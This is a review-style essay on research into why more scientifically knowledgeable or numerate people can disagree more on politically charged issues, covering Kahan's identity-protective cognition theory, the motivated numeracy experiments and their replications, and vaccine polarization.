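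According to the abstract, hierarchical individualists with more knowledge were more concerned about immigration, but the regressions do not support this. Among egalitarian communitarians, each extra correct answer on the five-question numeracy test was associated with a score 0.12 points higher. Among hierarchical individualists, the score was practically unchanged (0.02 points lower). The gap between the groups grows from about 0.5 points among people one standard deviation below average on numeracy to about 0.8 among people one standard deviation above. Almost all of this growth comes from egalitarian communitarians, who are more favourable at higher numeracy. The immigration questions measure attitudes, so there is no scientific consensus to compare the answers with.

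*Understanding factual belief polarization* (Rekker and Harteveld, 2022) studied beliefs about facts, using a survey from the 2021 Dutch parliamentary election. People estimated how likely it is that humans are the main cause of climate change, how many times more the richest tenth of households earn than the poorest tenth, and what share of the population are immigrants or their children. Rekker and Harteveld compared people with opposed views on the related policies.

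The divide over climate change was by far the largest. People most opposed to climate measures put the chance that humans are the main cause at 37 percent, and people most in favour put it at 91 percent. This gap was about 14 points wider among people with higher education, because educated opponents gave lower estimates than less educated opponents, while educated supporters gave higher estimates than less educated supporters. On inequality, there was weak evidence that the gap widened with education, but that evidence disappears under the more usual two-sided test. On immigration, opponents gave higher estimates than supporters, but education did not widen the gap and if anything narrowed it.

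Comparing people by their policy views has a drawback, because the gap between them could widen with education even if nobody was protecting an identity. A person might oppose climate measures because she doubts that humans are causing the warming, and educated people may be better at working out which policies follow from their beliefs.

The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers study a new risk from the start. *Study finds coronavirus-related polarization is stronger among people higher in cognitive ability* (Dolan, 2021) describes research by Brittany Shoots-Reinhard and colleagues, who followed 1,267 Americans from February to July 2020. Liberals saw the virus as a greater threat than conservatives did, and the difference was larger among people with high verbal ability. Numerical ability did not have this effect. The team found a similar pattern for verbal ability in a separate survey of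 4,494 people, where it also went with wider gaps over a ban on certain semi-automatic rifles and over "Medicare for All", a proposal for universal public health insurance. Savadori and colleagues add that numeracy did widen the gap over COVID-19 until the researchers controlled for verbal ability. A study that measures only numeracy may therefore attribute to numerical skill an effect of general or verbal ability.

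Ruisch, Moore and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Left‐Right Divide Through the Lens of a Global Crisis*, found that science literacy and knowledge of the virus contributed little, if anything, to the divide between liberals and conservatives in their responses to the pandemic. Trust in scientists and in President Trump mattered most. So a difference in knowledge was not the main reason the two sides disagreed, but this result does not show whether the divide was wider among better-informed people.

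### Vaccines in 2026

American opinion has recently changed most on vaccines, though how far the parties have moved apart depends on the question. Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2026) reports that in February, 92 percent of Democrats and 81 percent of Republicans said that vaccines for diseases such as measles are safe for children, shares little changed from 2020. KFF (2026), a health policy research organization, found in the autumn that Democrats and Republicans both had high confidence in many long-standing childhood vaccines.

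The gap is much wider when pollsters ask how important vaccination is. According to WWNR's *More Americans call childhood vaccines extremely important, Gallup finds*, about two-thirds of Democrats but 27 percent of Republicans called it extremely important in October 2026. In 2001 the figures were 66 and 62 percent, so almost all of the change has been among Republicans. Party leaders have also changed their positions. KFF's *Midterm Election Update* (2026) describes how federal policy under the Trump administration has shifted towards recommending fewer childhood vaccines and casting more doubt on the safety and effectiveness of some of them.

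None of these polls compares people with more and less scientific knowledge. Pennycook and colleagues' data do. They show only a small party gap on vaccine safety, with sophisticated people in both parties more likely to call vaccines safe. In an older survey mentioned by Drummond and Fischhoff, liberals trusted scientists as a source on vaccines more than conservatives did, and this gap widened with education. The two results are compatible because trusting scientists on vaccines is different from thinking vaccines are safe.

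The table sets out where the gap widens with knowledge or ability, and where it does not.

| Issue | Country | Does the gap widen? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | United States, Netherlands | Yes, on most measures | Drummond and Fischhoff; Pennycook and colleagues; Rekker and Harteveld |
| Evolution, Big Bang | United States | Yes, on most measures | Drummond and Fischhoff; Pennycook and colleagues |
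| Funding of stem cell research | United States | Yes | Drummond and Fischhoff |
| Ambiguity of sex, gender wage gap | United States | Yes, with one party moving | Pennycook and colleagues |
| COVID-19, rifle ban, Medicare for All | United States | Yes, with verbal ability | Dolan |
| Attitudes to immigration | Italy (Trento) | Yes, with one group moving | Savadori and colleagues |
| Income inequality | Netherlands | Weak evidence | Rekker and Harteveld |
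| Number of immigrants | Netherlands | No, though there is a gap | Rekker and Harteveld |
| Nanotechnology | United States | No, though there is a religious gap | Drummond and Fischhoff |
| Vaccine safety | United States | No, though there is a small gap | Pennycook and colleagues |
| Genetically modified food | United States | No, and there is little or no gap | Drummond and Fischhoff; Pennycook and colleagues |

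### Why one vaccine became political and another did not

If knowledge can widen the gap only after an issue has become a badge of group identity, something must cause that change. Kahan and Landrum (2017), in *A Tale of Two Vaccines*, look for the cause by comparing the vaccines against hepatitis B and human papillomavirus (HPV), which Americans reacted to very differently. Both viruses spread through sex and can cause cancer, so we might expect religious conservatives to object to both vaccines.

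The hepatitis B vaccine met no such opposition. After the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended it for everyone, states added it to the vaccines children need for school. Public-health boards normally make these decisions, away from party politics. By the time the HPV vaccine was causing a national argument, over 90 percent of thirteen- and fourteen-year-olds had received the hepatitis B vaccine.

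In 2006, Merck applied for fast-track approval of its HPV vaccine, which limited the vaccine to girls at first because only women were known to face a serious enough risk. Newspapers then ran stories about whether vaccinating young girls would encourage promiscuity. Merck also paid for a campaign, run through a women's group known for supporting sex education and abortion rights, to have state legislatures make the vaccine compulsory. Dozens of states considered the proposal, and all but one rejected it. Kahan and Landrum argue that Americans therefore first heard of the vaccine through a fight between familiar political enemies, when they might have heard of it from their children's doctor.

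Religious conservative groups had publicly promised not to oppose the HPV vaccine as long as it was not compulsory, which is the best evidence that the controversy was avoidable. An experiment described in *Fixing the Communications Failures* (Kahan, 2010) also suggests that people were responding to who was on each side. Participants read arguments about the vaccine from invented experts. When an expert who seemed hierarchical and individualist attacked the vaccine and one who seemed egalitarian and communitarian defended it, readers with those values moved further apart. When the experts swapped arguments, the polarization disappeared.

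However, two vaccines are a small sample, and they differed in more than Merck's marketing. The HPV vaccine was initially for girls only, which might have caused a dispute even without the campaign for compulsory vaccination. The comparison also doesn't directly test the effect of knowledge. Kahan and Landrum expect the best reasoners to be the most polarized on issues like this, but the HPV evidence they discuss compares people with different values, not people with more and less scientific knowledge. This evidence helps explain how a gap between groups opens, but doesn't show whether knowledge then widens it.

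### Can the condition be stated in advance?

Once the results are known, it is easy to say that climate change had become a badge of identity and genetically modified food had not. If the only evidence that an issue is a badge is that opinion divides by party, then the claim that knowledge polarizes opinion on such issues means only that knowledge widens existing gaps. That claim could still be false, and the religious gap over nanotechnology is a counterexample. Drummond and Fischhoff explain that case by saying that few people knew where their religious group stood, but they report no measurement of this.

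Asking people which issues they think are politically divisive is not a good enough way to identify badges independently. Pennycook and colleagues asked a separate sample this question before their main surveys. People rated all 17 issues as divisive to some degree, but the gap consistently widened with sophistication on only five.

Another way is to look at what parties say. In 2021, two Dutch radical right parties questioned in their manifestos whether humans contribute to global warming, and the Dutch gap over climate change widens with education. But immigration is also a central issue for these parties, and the gap in estimates of the number of immigrants does not widen with education. A defender of the condition could reasonably reply that the parties argue about whether there are too many immigrants, not how many there are. But then the condition has to apply to particular claims rather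 than whole issues, and a researcher would have to record which claims parties dispute before looking at the survey results.

In *A risky science communication environment for vaccines*, Kahan wrote in 2013 that researchers can predict controversies over risk as well as explain them. His research group describes the HPV vaccine controversy as "foreseeable and foreseen" on its page about the vaccine. Kahan also warned that describing childhood vaccination as a partisan issue could make it one. At the time, according to Science 2.0, he described hostility to vaccines as "unshared by any recognizable segment of the population".

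Researchers can now test the condition on a new case, the party gap over the importance of childhood vaccination. If vaccination has become a badge of party identity, a survey that also measures science literacy should find the widest gap among the most literate people. If literate Republicans still value vaccination more than other Republicans do, and the gap is no wider among literate people, then a partisan fight is not enough to produce the pattern.

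## How could protecting one's identity make informed people disagree more?

Kahan attributes the widening gap to identity-protective cognition. On this theory, people who know more science and reason better disagree more because they are better at keeping their beliefs in line with their group's, which they do without realizing it. Kahan argues that this can be sensible for each person who does it.

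### What a person gains by agreeing with her friends

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) imagine an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who admits worrying about climate change, and an English professor in Boston who tells her colleagues that the scientific consensus is a "hoax". Both might lose the goodwill of people they rely on. Yet neither has a noticeable effect on the climate, because one person's votes and purchases barely affect policy or emissions.

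An example with invented numbers shows how lopsided the choice is between accepting climate science and siding with one's group. Suppose that 100 million people in a country of 300 million reject climate science, and that each one who comes to accept it raises the chance of a good climate policy by one in 100 million. The policy would be worth $1,000 to each resident, so someone who changes her mind has an expected gain of a thousandth of a cent. If she breaks with her group alone, she has a 10 percent chance of losing friends and work that she values at $5,000, an expected loss of $500.

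| | She alone changes her mind | All 100 million do |
|---|---|---|
| Her expected gain from the policy | $0.00001 | $1,000 |
| Her expected social loss | $500 | $500 at most |
| Her overall result | A loss of about $500 | A gain of at least $500 |

So each person does best by staying with her group, although everyone would be better off if they all changed their minds. Kahan and colleagues call this the "tragedy of the risk-perception commons", after the shared pasture that herders ruin because each gains by adding another cow. The comparison is inexact because a herder gains by adding a cow whatever the others do, while the refinery worker would have little to fear from accepting climate science if her coworkers accepted it too. A group might therefore change its position quickly after its leaders do, as Republican activists did on price controls in 1971.

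The argument also assumes that people care mainly about themselves. In the example, one person's change of mind is worth a thousandth of a cent to her but $3,000 to the country, which is six times her expected social loss. If she gave strangers' interests the same weight as her own, she would have good reason to get the science right.

Another difficulty is that the refinery worker's colleagues can only punish what she says and does, so she could accept the science privately and keep quiet. Kahan (2016) argues in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2* that beliefs matter because they reliably lead people to act in ways that show whose side they are on. She would presumably find it harder to pretend for years that she rejects the science than to actually reject it.

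If the payoff argument is right, paying people for correct answers should make them less biased, because it gives them a reason to care about accuracy. Kahan describes an experiment by Khanna and Sood (2016) in which payment reduced bias among highly numerate people interpreting data on gun control. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) found that payment also reduces the gap between parties on factual quizzes. They concluded that the gap "may be more illusory than real", because unpaid people enjoy giving answers that favour their party.

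Kahan disagrees with the two studies that paid people for correct answers. He thinks the unpaid answers better resemble political life, because nobody pays voters to be right about global warming. He also distrusts both studies' samples of online workers, who may say whatever they expect researchers to reward. Neither the studies nor his objections settle whether payment changes what people believe or only what they are willing to say.

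### How skill could widen the gap

Protecting one's identity can explain why informed people disagree more only if they are better at acting on the motive to agree with their group. The motive alone doesn't explain it, since uninformed people have the same motive.

People tend to prefer information that supports their side, and those who know some science might be better at finding it. For example, a climate sceptic who understands temperature records can look up the years in which warming seemed to slow, while one who doesn't has to rely on what he happens to come across.

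People also check unwelcome evidence more carefully than welcome evidence. Suppose two readers dislike a study's conclusion. One notices that the study had only 40 participants and no control group, and rejects it for good reasons. The other finds no flaws because he doesn't know what to look for. If the first reader never checks the studies she likes, she will end up with a biased view even though all her criticisms were correct. Knowledge should also help her invent counter-arguments when a study has no obvious flaw, which is why Taber and Lodge expected more bias from politically sophisticated students.

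Most people can't check climate science for themselves, so their beliefs about it depend largely on whom they trust. In 2011, Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman asked a large, nationally representative sample of American adults whether fictional scientists with impressive credentials were experts. The researchers varied the positions these scientists took on climate change, nuclear waste and concealed handguns. People were more likely to consider a scientist an expert when he took the position usual in their own cultural group. If people count experts in this way, both sides can sincerely believe that most experts agree with them.

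It is less clear why skill should matter here, because noticing that a scientist disagrees with one's group takes little numeracy. Well-informed people may know better where their group stands, but the 2011 study compared people by their values, not by their skill.

### Bias as a lazy shortcut

Many psychologists divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. They trace most biases to relying too much on System 1. According to the science comprehension thesis, following one's group is a System 1 shortcut. But the gap in the 2012 survey widened with skill, so Kahan concludes that the problem is too much rationality, not too little.

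The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who popularized the two systems, also warned against assuming that deliberation would settle the dispute over climate change. According to the Cultural Cognition Project's *Climate change polarization "fast and slow"*, he said in a 2012 lecture that often "system 2 is just the spokesperson for system 1". He meant that people often use careful reasoning (system 2) to defend conclusions they reached by intuition (system 1).

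The survey evidence against the shortcut view is not decisive. Tests of numeracy and reflection measure what people can do when a researcher gives them a problem, not what they do when they read the news. A good mathematician may be as lazy as anyone else about politics. But if everyone were equally lazy, the gap between the two sides would be the same size at every level of skill, so a defender of the shortcut view still has to explain why it grows with skill.

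### What the theory predicts

The theory predicts that group identity will be more strongly linked to people's positions as their reasoning skill increases, but only on issues where a position has come to signal group membership. American surveys on climate change and evolution fit this prediction, although nobody can reliably tell in advance which issues will become like this.

If the theory is right, liberals and conservatives should both show the bias, since both have friends and colleagues to please. Some psychologists think conservatives are more prone to it, based partly on how conservatives describe their own thinking in questionnaires. Kahan objects that people are poor judges of their own reasoning, and that scores on performance tests such as the cognitive reflection test don't correlate meaningfully with ideology.

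In *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, Kahan (2013) told some people that those who accept climate change score higher on the cognitive reflection test, and others that sceptics do. People on both sides considered the test more valid when told their own side did better, and the effect was equally strong on the left and the right. He still regards the question as unresolved.

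Both sides can be equally biased without their beliefs moving by the same amount. An informed liberal's knowledge and loyalties both push her towards accepting climate science, while an informed conservative's knowledge pushes him towards accepting it and his loyalties push him away. So the theory is compatible with surveys in which skill raises acceptance on the left but doesn't change it on the right. This also makes the theory hard to refute with surveys, because almost any widening gap would fit it.

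A better test is how people handle new evidence. Kahan defines politically motivated reasoning by the weight people give to evidence. In probability theory, this weight is the likelihood ratio, or how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a reader thinks a study's result is four times as probable if a gun law works as if it doesn't. If she would have called the same study worthless had it pointed the other way, her loyalties have altered the ratio. Kahan therefore recommends giving people evidence that is identical except for which side it supports, and seeing whether they weigh it differently. On his theory, the difference should be largest among the best reasoners.

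### Science curiosity and open-mindedness

Science curiosity, the desire for scientific information for its own sake, goes with scientific knowledge but doesn't seem to widen the gap. While studying audiences for science films, Kahan's team noticed that, on both sides, more curious people's views of disputed risks tended to differ from less curious people's in the same direction. In *Science Curiosity and Political Information Processing* (2017), Kahan, Landrum and colleagues tested whether this might be because curious people read more of what surprises them, including evidence against their own side.

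The researchers asked people to choose the more interesting of two news stories about climate change. One group chose between a familiar sceptical headline, about "still more evidence" that warming had slowed, and a surprising one about Arctic ice melting faster than expected. The other group chose between a familiar headline linking warming to extreme weather and a surprising sceptical one about growing ice in the Antarctic. Scientific American's *Why Smart People Are Vulnerable to Putting Tribe Before Truth* reports a sample of 750 Americans.

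According to the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight*, moderately curious people were 32 percentage points more likely than moderately incurious ones to choose the story that went against their politics. The margin of error was 19 points, so the true difference could be as small as 13 points or as large as 51. The headlines also limit what the result means, because a taste for surprise leads people to opposing evidence only when that evidence is more surprising than the alternative.

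PBS's *Scientific curiosity could bridge partisan divide, new study says* reports that moderately curious liberal Democrats had a 44 percent chance of choosing a surprising sceptical story, so they slightly preferred the familiar one. PBS also notes that the results don't show whether reading changed anyone's mind. A person can choose an article out of curiosity and then look for flaws in it.

Dawson and colleagues (2024) tested hypotheses they had registered in advance and found that how well people judged the reliability of evidence was more closely related to curiosity and positive attitudes to science than to numerical skill. This supports the idea that curiosity and skill do different things, but it is weaker evidence that curiosity reduces polarization.

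Kahan and Corbin found that the partisan gap over climate change is wider among people who score higher on actively open-minded thinking, even though such thinking should, almost by definition, work against bias. As PoliSciData notes, this counts against blaming the dispute on closed-minded conservatives. But the standard measure of open-minded thinking relies on people's descriptions of their own attitudes to evidence. Kahan's objection to self-reports therefore applies here too, since some high scorers may be less open-minded in practice than their answers suggest.

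Jonathan Baron's *Comment on Kahan and Corbin* (2017) suggests that open-mindedness may mainly affect which political side people identify with. In the same data, open-minded thinking was substantially correlated with liberalism, while cognitive reflection had no correlation with politics. If open-mindedness leads some conservatives to become liberals, the open-minded people who remain conservative are an unusual group. Comparing them with open-minded liberals would not show how open-mindedness affects beliefs about the climate.

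### Is the reasoning really motivated?

The philosophers Glüer-Pagin and Spectre argue in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024) that Kahan's explanation of why skill matters involves no motivated reasoning in his own sense of the term. His explanation concerns an experiment in which people read a table of results about gun control that, at a glance, suggests the opposite of what a careful calculation shows. According to Kahan, people who dislike their first impression do the calculation, and the numerate ones get it right, while people who like their first impression stop there, however numerate they are.

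The people who calculate do so because they have a motive to, and they reason correctly. The others stop before they work out what the evidence shows, so nobody works it out and then gives it too little weight.

Glüer-Pagin and Spectre also find a gap in Kahan's account. Many numerate people do the calculation when the table is about a skin cream, which threatens nobody's identity, so the absence of a threat can't explain why they skip it when a table about gun control seems to support their view. They may be afraid of what they would find, but that is a motive for not reasoning, much like avoiding a newspaper one disagrees with.

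This is a good objection to Kahan's definition, but a weaker one to the general idea. Someone who checks only unwelcome evidence ends up with one-sided beliefs even if she makes no mistakes, and loyalty to her group could determine when she checks.

The more serious problem is that loyalty may not be needed to explain the checking. People usually agreed with their group before they saw the evidence, and anyone might look harder at a result that seems wrong. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre cite Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, who argue that experiments like Kahan's can't separate the effect of identity from that of these earlier beliefs. Kahan answers that identity causes both the earlier belief and the weight a person gives to new evidence. But that person may have formed the earlier belief from sources she had good reason to trust, in which case her doubts about the new evidence could be reasonable.

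The philosopher Daniel Williams thinks researchers won't get past this impasse without a better theory of how attachment to a group produces motivated reasoning.

### Is it irrational?

When Kahan says that such beliefs can be "perfectly rational", he means practically rational, in that they serve a person's interests. Epistemic rationality depends on whether a belief fits the evidence. A belief that someone would have kept whatever the evidence showed is epistemically irrational, even if it helps her keep her friends. Ebrahimi (2025) conflates the two in an opinion article, *Climate Change Denial as Identity Defence*, when he writes that resistance to climate science is not irrational because it is "an adaptive strategy to preserve coherence and control".

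The numerate person who skips a calculation is a harder case because she never misjudges evidence she has worked through. Some philosophers hold that people can be at fault for lacking evidence they could easily have obtained, which would make her belief epistemically irrational. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre suggest a simpler reason. Comparing two numbers at a glance is an unreliable way to read such a table, so a belief based on it may be irrational regardless of what other evidence she could have obtained.

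COVID-19 casts doubt on the practical claim as well. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre point out that scepticism about the vaccines became a mark of membership in some conservative groups, and that people risked their lives by refusing vaccination. The argument for the practical claim depends on mistakes doing the individual almost no harm, which is true of climate change but was not true of the vaccines. Some people may have valued their standing in the group enough to take the risk, or underestimated the danger. People may also get into the habit of siding with their group on issues where mistakes do them little harm, and keep doing so when the harm is serious.

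## Do experiments show that better reasoners are more biased?

The best-known test of Kahan's theory uses a small table of numbers that researchers can relabel to support either side. Using this test in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) concluded that numerate people use their skill selectively and are therefore more biased than others on politically charged data. This hypothesis, called motivated numeracy, became influential after the team first circulated the paper in 2013. Most later experiments have also found that people favour their own side when they read such data, but have not found that numerate people do so more.

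### A table that misleads at a glance

In April and May 2013, 1,111 American adults recruited through the polling firm YouGov read about a fictional study and said what its results showed. Some of them read that researchers had given a new skin rash cream to one group of patients but not to another, and had counted how many in each group got better or worse.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share who got better |
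|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 84% |

The correct answer is that patients who used the cream were more likely to get worse than those who didn't. Of the 298 who used it, 75 percent got better, compared with 84 percent of the 128 who didn't. But participants saw only the four counts, not the percentages. The cream seems to work because 223 patients got better with it and only 107 without it, but that is because far more patients used it.

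Most people take one of two shortcuts with tables like this. Some compare the two numbers in the top row (223 and 75) and ignore the patients who didn't use the cream. Others compare the two numbers in the first column (223 and 107) and ignore the difference in group size. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts give the wrong answer.

Other participants saw the same four numbers with the column headings swapped, so that 223 patients got worse with the cream and the correct answer was that the cream helped. The swap reversed the result without changing the arithmetic.

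The remaining participants saw the same numbers in a table about gun control. The rows now stood for cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns in public, and the columns for cities where crime had fallen or risen. In one version, the correct answer was that cities with a ban were more likely to see crime rise. This answer is concordant for conservative Republicans, meaning that it supports their group's usual position, and discordant for liberal Democrats. The other version swapped the headings, which reversed the correct answer and made it concordant for liberal Democrats and discordant for conservative Republicans.

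The shortcuts give a welcome answer when the correct one conflicts with a person's views, and an unwelcome answer when the correct one fits them. If numerate people calculate only when their first impression is unwelcome, as Kahan thinks, numeracy should help much more with tables whose correct answer fits their views than with tables whose correct answer conflicts with them. If the science comprehension thesis is right, numeracy should help with both.

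### What Kahan and colleagues found

Fifty-nine percent of people got the problem wrong, which is worse than random guessing. Even among people in the top half for numeracy, only 48 percent of those who saw the skin cream table got it right. Among people who answered at least seven of the nine numeracy questions correctly, 75 percent of those who saw the skin cream table got it right, compared with 57 percent of those who saw the gun control table.

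To measure bias, the team used a regression to compare people who answered seven questions correctly on the numeracy test with people who answered three correctly. The more numerate group was 45 percentage points more likely to read the gun control table correctly when the right answer fit their politics than when it conflicted with them. In the less numerate group, the difference was 25 points. Liberals and conservatives did not differ meaningfully in how well they read the skin cream table.

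The next table compares a person with seven correct answers to a person with three. It shows how many percentage points more likely the person with seven was to read the gun control table correctly, with margins of error in brackets.

| | Concordant answer | Discordant answer |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative Republican | 21 (±16) | 3 (±16) |
| Liberal Democrat | 32 (±20) | 11 (±20) |

Kahan's theory predicts this pattern, but the evidence for it is weaker than its fame suggests. The extra bias among numerate people was 20 points with a margin of error of 16, so it could be anywhere from 4 to 36 points. The key interaction in the regression was barely significant (z = 2.17, where the threshold is 1.96). If the true effect were as large as the estimate, a second experiment of the same size would detect it only about six or seven times in ten. One failed replication would therefore be only weak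 evidence against the effect.

The team also decided to fit a curved relationship between numeracy and accuracy after looking at plots of the results. The curve fit better than a straight line, but choosing a model this way makes it easier to mistake a chance pattern for a real one.

A person of average politics and numeracy was 26 points more likely to read the table correctly when it showed crime rising under the ban than when it showed crime falling. Kahan and colleagues suggest this was because many people of all political outlooks expected a ban to be ineffective. If so, expectations can affect how people read a table even when they have no partisan reason to prefer one answer.

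### The experiment on cognitive reflection

Kahan's 2013 experiment seemed to show the same thing with a task that required no arithmetic. People judged the cognitive reflection test after hearing which side of the climate debate did better on it. Those who scored highest on the test were the most likely to judge the evidence in line with their politics.

However, Kahan and colleagues later said that the evidence in this experiment was complex enough for a casual reader to miss its political implications. A reader who doesn't notice that the evidence helps her side can't favour it for that reason, so she will look unbiased. Reflective people may have shown more bias because more of them understood what the evidence implied, not because they were more biased once they understood it. The gun control table is a better test in this respect, because nobody could miss that it was about gun control.

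### The first replications

In 2017, Ballarini and Sloman reported the first published failure to replicate the numeracy result. According to *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020), their study had only 55 participants, almost all of them liberal, and deserves little weight.

Kahan and Ellen Peters replied the same year in *Rumors of the "Nonreplication" of the "Motivated Numeracy Effect" are greatly exaggerated*. They reported that they had successfully repeated the experiment with 1,596 people, a larger sample than the original. But Connor and colleagues point out that a replication by the original researchers is less persuasive than one by somebody else. Kahan and Peters also argued that a proper test needs a large sample that represents ordinary Americans, and that other attempts may have failed because they used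 small samples of people who were easy to recruit.

*Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025) discusses an American experiment from 2020 that tested whether the effect depends on how hard the problem is. About 1,200 online workers read easy, intermediate or difficult tables on several topics, including gun control and climate change. People did better when the correct answer suited their politics. Numerate people did better on every kind of problem, but numeracy did not change the size of the bias. Because of an oversight, however, participants could always get the right answer by comparing the two numbers in the top row. The experiment therefore lacked the tempting wrong answer that Kahan's explanation depends on, so it is not a close replication.

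Connor and colleagues tested 746 people, mostly British, on whether a stricter entry policy made radicalization among recent immigrants rise or fall. They measured cultural worldview instead of political party. Accuracy depended on whether the correct answer suited a person's worldview (p = 0.03 for one worldview scale and 0.04 for the other), but they found no sign that numeracy magnified this bias (p = 0.72 and 0.87).

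The null result on magnification is weak, because the team ran out of money before reaching its planned 1,600 participants. The team calculated that its sample was large enough to detect only an effect nearly twice the size of the bias it had found. The numeracy test was also rather easy (the average score was 5.4 out of 7), so it could not separate very numerate people from moderately numerate ones. All participants also spent about ten minutes researching the topic online before seeing the table, which may have changed how they read it.

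One independent team, Nurse and Grant, replicated the effect in 504 Australians, using a table about climate change. Connor and colleagues count the replication as a success, as do later reviewers. But the sample was less than half the size of the original, and small experiments that reach significance tend to overestimate the effect.

### Why the tallies differ

Researchers disagree about how many replications have succeeded, partly because they use "motivated numeracy" for two different things. Connor and colleagues say they reproduced the effect, meaning that people favoured their own side. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists the same study as a failure because numerate people were no more biased than others. Stagnaro and colleagues use the term as Kahan's theory requires, because a bias that is equally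 strong at every level of numeracy can't explain why numerate people are more divided.

The same ambiguity affects *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021). Stagnaro and colleagues class its results as mixed. Gustafsson and colleagues cite it as confirming that people read data in line with their beliefs, but not as evidence for or against magnification. The two descriptions are compatible, but calling the paper simply a successful replication goes further than either.

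Stagnaro and colleagues count one success, six failures and three mixed results in the earlier independent work. Connor and colleagues also credit two other American teams with successes that are missing from this list. One of those teams found that liberals and conservatives both misread data on topics including health care, nuclear power and same-sex marriage. That shows bias on both sides, but doesn't by itself show whether numeracy makes it worse.

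A tally also counts an experiment on 55 people the same as one on 1,500. A single large test on a good sample is more useful.

### The large American test

Stagnaro and colleagues designed their experiment to answer the objection about samples. In January 2022 they tested 2,355 Americans from AmeriSpeak, a panel that recruits by random sampling and so represents the population better than a group of volunteers. They consulted one of the original study's authors, who agreed that the panel was representative enough. They registered their hypotheses before collecting the data.

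Each person read about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation, which had all been highly polarizing in a pretest. They gave their position on the topic, took a nine-question numeracy test, and then read a table comparing cities that had and hadn't adopted a policy. The table used the same four numbers as Kahan and colleagues had, so both shortcuts again led to the wrong answer.

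People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer was concordant with their views. More numerate people were also more accurate. But the interaction between concordance and numeracy was only 0.002 (p = 0.94), so a concordant answer gave practically the same advantage at every level of numeracy.

In the 2022 data, the same increase in numeracy was associated with an 11.1-point gain in accuracy on concordant tables and an 11.0-point gain on discordant ones. In the original experiment, a person with seven correct answers had an average advantage over a person with three of about 27 points on concordant tables, but only 7 on discordant ones. The 2022 data showed no such difference among either liberal Democrats or conservative Republicans, even when the analysis allowed for a curved relationship, as Kahan and colleagues had done.

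The results for gun control, the topic of the original experiment, leaned against Kahan's prediction. A concordant answer raised accuracy by 19 points among people with below-median numeracy, but by only 2 points among those above the median. We would expect this if numeracy protected people from bias, but the interaction was not significant (p = 0.089). Only about 470 people saw the gun control table, compared with roughly 550 in the original, so this part of the experiment has no more statistical power than Kahan's. The results for taxation leaned towards Kahan's prediction, but were not significant either (p = 0.069). Neither result is good evidence of a real difference between topics.

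The combined result is much stronger. All 2,355 people read a political table, about four times as many as in the original experiment, where half the sample read about skin cream instead. The researchers also tested whether numerate people rely more on their existing beliefs about a policy, whatever their party, and found no sign of this (p = 0.80). Controlling for those beliefs reduced the advantage of a concordant answer only from 9.3 points to 8.1.

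The experiment had no neutral table like the skin cream one, so it can't show whether numeracy helps less with political data than with neutral data. It also tested only one kind of reasoning, once, in a survey that took about 11 minutes. Kahan's experiment included a neutral table but shared the other limits. Those shared limits are reasons to be cautious about applying either result to political life, but they don't explain why the results differ.

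### Does clearer data reduce the bias?

Presenting data more clearly should help people read it correctly if they fall back on their beliefs because the problem is hard, but not if they are determined to protect their group's position.

The American experiment of 2020 found that simpler numbers made little difference to the bias, but as Gustafsson and colleagues note, readers still had to realize that they needed proportions and then work them out. A 2017 study by Dieckmann and colleagues was more encouraging. People read a forecast that a law allowing concealed guns would prevent between 500 and 9,000 sexual assaults. Supporters of gun rights tended to think the higher figures more likely, and people less favourable to guns the lower ones. This bias was substantially smaller when people saw a graph showing that the middle of the range was most likely.

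Gustafsson and colleagues ran two experiments with about 1,000 British adults in each. The political table showed whether support for Islamic extremism had risen or fallen in German towns that relaxed their rules on Muslim prayer rooms. As in Kahan's table, the rates to compare were 75 and 84 percent. The team measured ideology with a scale of right-wing authoritarianism, which covers attitudes to law and order, religion and traditional morality. Its main analysis compared only people who scored more than one standard deviation above or below the average.

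Everyone answered twice, the second time with help. In the first experiment, the help was a written explanation of the calculation. In the second, it was a table with the percentages already filled in. The table below shows how many points more accurate people were when the correct answer suited their ideology. The paper doesn't give the second-attempt figures for the first experiment, but they can be calculated from its averages over both attempts.

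| | First attempt | Second attempt, with help |
|---|---|---|
| Written explanation, low authoritarianism | 18 | 14 |
| Written explanation, high authoritarianism | 23 | 9 |
| Percentages in the table, low authoritarianism | 19 | 13 |
| Percentages in the table, high authoritarianism | 33 | 2 |

Gustafsson and colleagues conclude that percentages in the table substantially reduced the bias, while the explanation reduced it only slightly. I think the contrast is less clear. Averaged over the two groups, the gap fell from about 21 points to 11 with the explanation, and from about 26 to 8 with the percentages. Only the second fall was statistically significant, but each accuracy figure comes from about 40 people, so the margin of error on each gap is around 20 points. The written explanation also included the percentages, so the main difference may be that people had to read a paragraph to find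 them.

There was also no comparison group that answered twice without help, so some of the improvement may come from a second look. The skin cream was not as neutral as intended, either. In the first experiment, people high in authoritarianism were right 68 percent of the time when the cream reduced rashes and 36 percent when it made them worse, perhaps because they expected a skin cream to work. But this 32-point gap did not recur in the second experiment, which suggests that groups this small can produce large differences by chance.

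Even so, many of those who misread the raw counts gave the correct, unwelcome answer once they could see the percentages. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that people will defend their group's position whatever the evidence. Group loyalty seems to have mattered most when the right answer took work to find.

### What is left of motivated numeracy?

The bias towards one's own side has replicated well. It appears in American and European samples, on topics from guns to immigration, and in the large test designed to give Kahan's hypothesis a fair chance. It may be smaller than the original experiment suggested. Stagnaro and colleagues found a difference of about 9 points, compared with 25 to 45 in the experiment by Kahan and colleagues. However, the original figures compare people with fairly strong political views, while the 9-point figure is an average over a broader group.

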